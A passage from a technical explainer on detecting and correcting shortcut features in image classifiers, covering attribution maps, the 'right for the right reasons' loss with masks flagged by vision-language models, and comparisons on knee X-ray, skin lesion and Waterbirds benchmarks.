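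Inserting a ruler into an image can help separate the ruler's own effect from the effect of covering the mole. An engineer can paste the same ruler beside the mole in one copy of the image and across it in another. If the "benign" logit rises by 3 in the first copy and by 5 in the second, about 3 comes from the ruler itself. The other 2 comes from hiding part of the mole or from the way the network combines the two features.

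An overlapping feature may also be a suppressor, as in the example of the cancelled watermark. Clark and colleagues warn against correcting a network in this case. Their networks trained with watermarks on half of each class performed equally well on images with and without watermarks. There was therefore no shortcut to remove, and correcting the networks could have made them less accurate.

### Reliance on something absent

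A network that has learned to associate tags with healthy knees may also treat a missing tag as evidence of arthritis. If it misclassifies an untagged healthy knee for this reason, an attribution map may have no pixels to highlight.

Bacha and George produced this error with photographs of sheep and cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and left the test images unaltered. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For a misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal, so a person judging that map would probably have considered the highlighted region a core feature.

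Their method looks for the cause in the training images instead. For a test image and a training image, it computes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss on each. The similarity between the two images is

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

where each ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A high value means that a further training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. The method then calculates how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, which gives a map of the training image.

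The training images that most influenced the predictions for the misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square, and the maps for those training images concentrated on the square. When Bacha and George increased the proportion of training images with the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's importance in the maps rose. This makes it less likely that the maps highlighted the square only because it was bright red. A direct check would be to paste a red square onto the misclassified sheep and see whether the network then classifies them correctly.

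An ordinary attribution map can sometimes reveal an absent feature if the feature always appears in the same place. On Birchfield's unmarked images, the Grad-CAM map for the network that had learned the marker still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. But this isn't reliable, because Grad-CAM missed Bacha and George's square in their example even though it also had a fixed position. A judge who sees a segment over an empty corner should at least check whether training images of some class often have something there.

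## Using flagged segments to correct the classifier

Once an engineer knows that a network relies on a tag, they can use the flagged segments to help correct the network. Koebler and colleagues combine the verdicts for each image into a correction mask, then train the original network further with a loss that penalises sensitivity to pixels inside the mask.

### From verdicts to a correction mask

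The correction mask for one image is

A = Σⱼ Rⱼ · 1[C = j]

Here C maps each pixel to its segment number, and Rⱼ is 1 if the judge labelled segment j spurious and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 for pixels in segment j and 0 elsewhere, so the mask covers every flagged segment in full.

An image with no flagged segments has an empty mask, so the penalty has no effect on it. Since 56% of the selected knee images had a tag, about 113 of the 256 masks would be empty if every verdict were right.

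### The loss, term by term

The loss comes from Ross and colleagues, who called it "right for the right reasons" (RRR). For images n, classes k and pixels i, it is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + γ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. This term is therefore small when the network gives the true class a high probability.

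The second term is the penalty, weighted by λ. The derivative in it measures how fast the summed log-probabilities would change if pixel i of image n changed slightly. Multiplying this derivative by the mask value Aₙᵢ keeps only the pixels in flagged segments. The third term, weighted by γ, discourages large network weights θ. Koebler and colleagues remove it by setting γ to 0.

The sum over classes may look odd, since raising the probability of one class lowers that of another. With two classes, let d be the difference between their logits. The derivative then simplifies to

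∂/∂xᵢ (log ŷ₁ + log ŷ₂) = (1 − 2ŷ₁) ∂d/∂xᵢ

The penalty for a masked pixel is therefore its squared effect on the logit difference, multiplied by (1 − 2ŷ₁)². This factor is 0.96 when ŷ₁ is 0.99, 0.04 when ŷ₁ is 0.6, and 0 when ŷ₁ is 0.5. The penalty is close to full strength for confident predictions, which suits a method that selects the images with the lowest entropy. A network could also reduce the penalty by making less confident predictions, although the cross-entropy term discourages this.

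Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and far from the decision boundary they should often be small. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked pixels because masks can be imprecise. If a loose Gaussian segment covers part of the joint, a penalty still lets the network use that part when doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty.

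### Setting the weight and mixing the batches

An engineer can't choose λ by accuracy on held-out images that contain the same shortcut, because a network that keeps the shortcut may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the cross-entropy and the penalty have similar magnitudes. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests. When λ was far too high, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than random guessing.

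They used λ = 1,000 in most experiments. Koebler and colleagues searched from 1 to 100,000 and used λ = 1 for both medical datasets. Since 1 was the lowest value they tried, a smaller one might have worked better. They describe this search as analogous to the one for DecoyMNIST, where they measured accuracy on the test set. If they also used the test images for the medical search, the results below are somewhat optimistic.

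Each training batch contains 8 of the selected images, with their masks, and 64 ordinary training images to keep the network from forgetting the core features it has learned. One pass through the 1,000 knee images takes about 16 batches, enough to use half of the 256 masked images. For DecoyMNIST, a pass through the 48,000 training images takes 750 batches, so each masked image appears about 23 times.

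An earlier experiment supports putting masked images in every batch. Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. Penalising the network for using the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, but this took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. When every batch included some masked images, 50 masks were enough.

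Training on the ordinary images also continues to reinforce the shortcut. If the two knee classes are equal in size, about 17 of the 64 ordinary images in a batch have a tag but no mask, compared with four or five tagged images among the 8 masked ones. The correction therefore has to generalise from the masked images to the rest.

### Results on DecoyMNIST

For the digits, Koebler and colleagues used a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They measured its accuracy on test images with random square shades, and also its alignment:

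μ = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ [Σᵢ Aₙᵢ |Φᵢ(xₙ)| / Σᵢ |Φᵢ(xₙ)|]

In this formula, A marks the true pixels of the grey square, Φ is the attribution map after correction and N is the number of test images. The alignment is the average share of absolute attribution that falls outside the square. If 40% falls inside the square in every image, the alignment is 0.6.

The square covers 16 of the 784 pixels, so a map with its attribution spread evenly over the image would score 0.98. A high score means the attribution is mostly outside the square, but it could be on the digit or on the blank background. Test accuracy is better evidence that the network has learned to use the digit.

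Both measures rose as λ increased, approaching the results of the same loss with the true masks. With true masks, Ross and colleagues had already restored test accuracy to the same network's level on plain MNIST. Segments flagged by an LVLM can therefore replace hand-drawn masks with little drop in performance, at least when the spurious feature is a plain square in a corner.

Koebler and colleagues report a drastic fall in accuracy at λ = 10⁵, where the cross-entropy becomes negligible. They also describe both measures as close to the true-mask results at that value, so the best setting seems to lie very near where accuracy collapses. Accuracy on the training images would fall as well, so anyone increasing λ should watch it.

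### Results on knees and skin

Koebler and colleagues compared their correction with three methods that don't use masks. Group subsampling discards training images until all groups are the same size. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with balanced groups. Both require labels that show which images contain the spurious feature. Just Train Twice doesn't need these labels for training. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong.

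The table gives the mean accuracy over seven random seeds:

| Method | Knees: average | Knees: worst group | Skin: average | Skin: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.588 | 0.030 | 0.740 | 0.230 |
| Correction with masks | 0.595 | 0.191 | 0.749 | 0.446 |
| Group subsampling | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.638 | 0.509 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.569 | 0.047 | 0.724 | 0.310 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 0.571 | 0.026 | 0.687 | 0.177 |

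Correction with masks was the only method that substantially improved worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering average accuracy. The gains in average accuracy, 0.008 on knees and 0.009 on skin, are smaller than the standard deviations between seeds (0.015 and 0.020), so they may be due to chance. The original network's results have no standard deviation, which suggests that the seeds varied only the correction. The method might do better or worse on another network.

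An unchanged average also hides losses in the other groups. The original knee network classified 235 of the 400 test images correctly, including 3 in the worst group. The corrected network classified about 238 correctly, including 19 in the worst group. If the same group was worst both times, the other three groups lost about 13 correct answers in total. On skin images, average accuracy over the other three groups fell from 91% to 85%. Some loss is expected, because the shortcut gave the right answer for many of those images.

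Subsampling did better in the worst group but lost much of its accuracy elsewhere, probably because it discarded so much data. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave about 50 of 1,000 knee images and 40 of 3,600 skin images. A similar shortage may explain the poor results of Deep Feature Reweighting. *Decompose-and-Compose*, by Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, reports that Deep Feature Reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% with more balanced data, on a well-known set of bird photographs.

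### Why the knee network is still poor

A worst-group accuracy of 0.19 is a large improvement on 0.03 but still much worse than guessing. Flipping a coin for each knee would give an accuracy of about 0.5 in each group, and the lowest of the four groups would typically score about 0.45. Even subsampling scored lower than this. The corrected network still relies heavily on the tag, or on something correlated with it.

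Better verdicts would not fix this. GPT-5 recognised every segment that contained a tag, yet correction with its verdicts raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.20, to 0.23. GPT-4o's verdicts raised it by 0.16, and the difference between the two gains is about one standard error if the runs are independent. GPT-4o-mini missed more than half of the tag segments, but its verdicts still raised worst-group accuracy by 0.09.

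The penalty may be part of the problem, because it measures the gradient only at the original image. If the tag has already saturated a unit, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though removing the tag would change the score. Training could therefore lower the penalty by flattening the network's response around the tag, without making it depend less on the tag.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make a related criticism. In a highly nonlinear network, a tiny change to the masked pixels can change the gradient drastically, so a small gradient at one point says little about nearby images. They propose penalising the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of the image:

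λ max ‖A ⊙ ∇f(x + A ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only masked pixels change. If the masked gradient stays below δ throughout this neighbourhood, no change of size ε to those pixels can move the output by more than δε. This follows from the mean value theorem, and Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound. The guarantee covers removing a tag only if ε is at least as large as the difference between the tag and plain film.

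Finding the true maximum is intractable for complex networks, so they approximate it by sampling random changes, searching along gradients, or computing an upper bound. They report 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods and find that masks for 20% of the training images can be enough. They also argue that plain RRR needs strong weight decay to suppress spurious features, which also makes core features harder to learn. Koebler and colleagues used no weight decay in their loss, which could be another reason for the small gain.

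Tests by Pahde and colleagues suggest that exact masks are not enough either. They gave RRR the true masks of their artificial timestamps and microscope rings, then measured how consistently the artefact's direction in activation space influenced the predictions, on a scale from 0 (no consistent influence) to 0.5 (the maximum). With RRR, the score was 0.19 for the ring and 0.30 for the timestamp. A version that penalises the gradient along the artefact's direction inside the network reduced these scores to 0.00 and 0.07, with about the same accuracy on clean images.

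That version needs only a label for each image, and it also works for brightness changes, which no mask can outline. Another variant requires no training because it removes the artefact's direction from the activations at each prediction, but it lowered clean accuracy on the timestamp dataset to 0.83, compared with 0.97 for both penalties. Pahde and colleagues call this kind of harm collateral damage, because removing a direction also removes any valid features entangled with it.

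The 1,000 training images may also be too few for the knee network to learn the signs of moderate arthritis, even without the tag. Two further experiments would help to find the cause. The first would correct the network with the exact pixels of the tags, and the second would train a network on the same knees without tags and measure how well it does. If that network also scored about 60%, no correction method could be expected to do much better on average.

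### Protecting the lesion on skin images

The judge follows different rules for the two medical datasets, so a knee mask covers only the segments with a tag, while a skin mask covers every segment that doesn't focus on the lesion. In an example from Koebler and colleagues, the skin mask covers every segment except the one over the lesion.

The skin masks therefore protect a core region instead of removing one named feature, but they can penalise useful evidence. According to the expert's description, an irregular border is one sign of malignancy, and a Gaussian segment may cut through that border, leaving part of it under the mask.

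The larger gain on skin images doesn't prove that this kind of mask is better, because the skin dataset also has more training images and four times as many masks. Trying both kinds of mask on the same dataset would separate these effects.

The correction also made the skin classifier slightly less sensitive to changes that affect the whole image. Koebler and colleagues altered the test images and compared how much accuracy fell with and without the correction. With the correction, the drop was smaller by 2.5 percentage points for changes in gamma (the brightness of the midtones), 2.2 for blur and 5.5 for contrast. All three improvements were statistically significant across the seven seeds.

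These gains may not come from ignoring spurious features. A mask that covers most of the image makes the network less sensitive to most of its input, and Ross and colleagues note that shrinking all input gradients can improve generalisation on its own. Training with random masks of the same area would show how much of the improvement comes from smaller gradients alone. The same control would be useful for the rise in worst-group accuracy.

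### Recombining parts of images

Researchers have also used attribution regions to train classifiers in several other ways. They tested these methods mostly on photographs with misleading backgrounds, so the results can't be ranked against those for knee and skin images. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background, such as a waterbird on water. Classifiers are usually least accurate on the groups of birds shown on the wrong background.

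In 2024, Noohdani and colleagues used attribution to build new training images. Their method hides the pixels with the lowest attribution in steps of 20% and records the loss at each step. The loss stays low until the hidden area reaches the evidence the network needs, then rises sharply. The method stops at that bend, which gives a mask m of the most predictive pixels. It then combines two images, x and x′, from different classes:

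x_new = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ (1 − m′) ⊙ x′ + (1 − m) ⊙ m′ ⊙ b

The new image combines the predictive part of x with the surroundings of x′ and keeps the label of x. The average colour b fills the gap left by the predictive part of x′. A waterbird on water and a landbird on land can produce a waterbird on land, one of the rare combinations. Retraining only the last layer on these images and the originals raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to 92.3%.

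This works only if someone knows whether the high-attribution part is core or spurious. On Waterbirds, the original network's attribution was higher on the bird than on the background, but on another dataset, which pairs each photograph with a handwritten digit as a shortcut, it was higher on the digit. Noohdani and colleagues try treating the high-attribution part as core across the whole dataset, then as spurious, and keep the option with the better worst-group accuracy on validation images. This takes far fewer decisions than judging each segment, but it requires group labels for the validation images and doesn't work for a dataset where the answer varies from image to image.

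The paper contrasts its approach with MaskTune, an earlier method that assumes high-attribution regions are spurious and hides them during further training. The results don't neatly match how well that assumption held. With MaskTune, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 86.4% on Waterbirds, where the assumption was mostly wrong, but fell from 72.8% to 65.8% on the dataset with digits, where it was mostly right.

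### Learned masks and two-stage selection

A network can also learn its own masks from the class labels. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) adds small modules that select which positions in the network's internal feature maps to keep. For difficult datasets, an extra loss gradually reduces the kept area to 25% or 35%. The classifier then uses only the remaining positions, on the theory that this restriction will lead the network to keep the features that generalise best.

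With its best settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 92.7% on Waterbirds, and from 39.6% to 78.1% on a harder version where every training bird has a matching background. Alshami and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that fell on the bird, which didn't always rise in step with accuracy. On the harder version, one setting raised worst-group accuracy by 34 percentage points but the attribution share by less than one.

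Masking internal features can fail because each position may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. For example, the features at a position over the bird can include information about the water around it. To prevent this, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) masks the input. A first network processes the whole image and selects the relevant patches. A second network makes the prediction, and every layer in it blocks attention to and from the other patches.

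This is a stronger restriction than RRR's, because the second network can't use the unselected patches at all. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.0% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on photographs of cats and dogs where indoor backgrounds are correlated with cats. Without the second network, it reached only 75.5% on the cat and dog photographs. Its disadvantages are that it requires running two networks and that the first one may select a spurious object.

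Aniraj and colleagues found an example of that risk when they let the first network divide the cat and dog pictures into eight parts. One part consistently covered indoor objects. Ignoring that part at test time, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%.

They also tested classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where a drainage tube is a shortcut because doctors insert it after the diagnosis. They measured how well the classifier ranked diseased images above healthy ones in the worst group, where guessing would score 50%. The single-stage method scored 48.1% and the two-stage method 65.9%. Removing a part that often contained tubes, along with patches that matched their part poorly, raised this to 69.0%. Masks from hand-drawn boxes gave 72.0%, so the worst group remained difficult even with human annotation.

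### Counterfactual augmentation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, hide the regions a network depends on most and train it to give the right answer without them. For a picture of a goose, their method searches for regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards a similar class, such as a coot. It keeps a region only if hiding it weakens the correct prediction but leaves the predicted class unchanged. It then fills the region with a mixture of blur, coarse image content and average colour, and adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

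The method hides evidence without checking whether it is spurious, so it may hide the goose's head as readily as a watermark. It is meant to make the network use more of the available evidence. Hiding a tag could help if the network learns to classify the knee without it, but this doesn't discourage the network from using the tag when it is visible.

For one network trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ordinary photographs and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes. The choice of region accounts for only a small part of the gain on artistic images. With the improved search but without the special filling, accuracy on them was 34.8%, so about 15 of the 18 percentage points came with the filling. Using Grad-CAM to choose the regions gave only 31.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that precise attribution matters, but their ablation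 doesn't include random regions with the same filling, which would show how much the attribution contributes.
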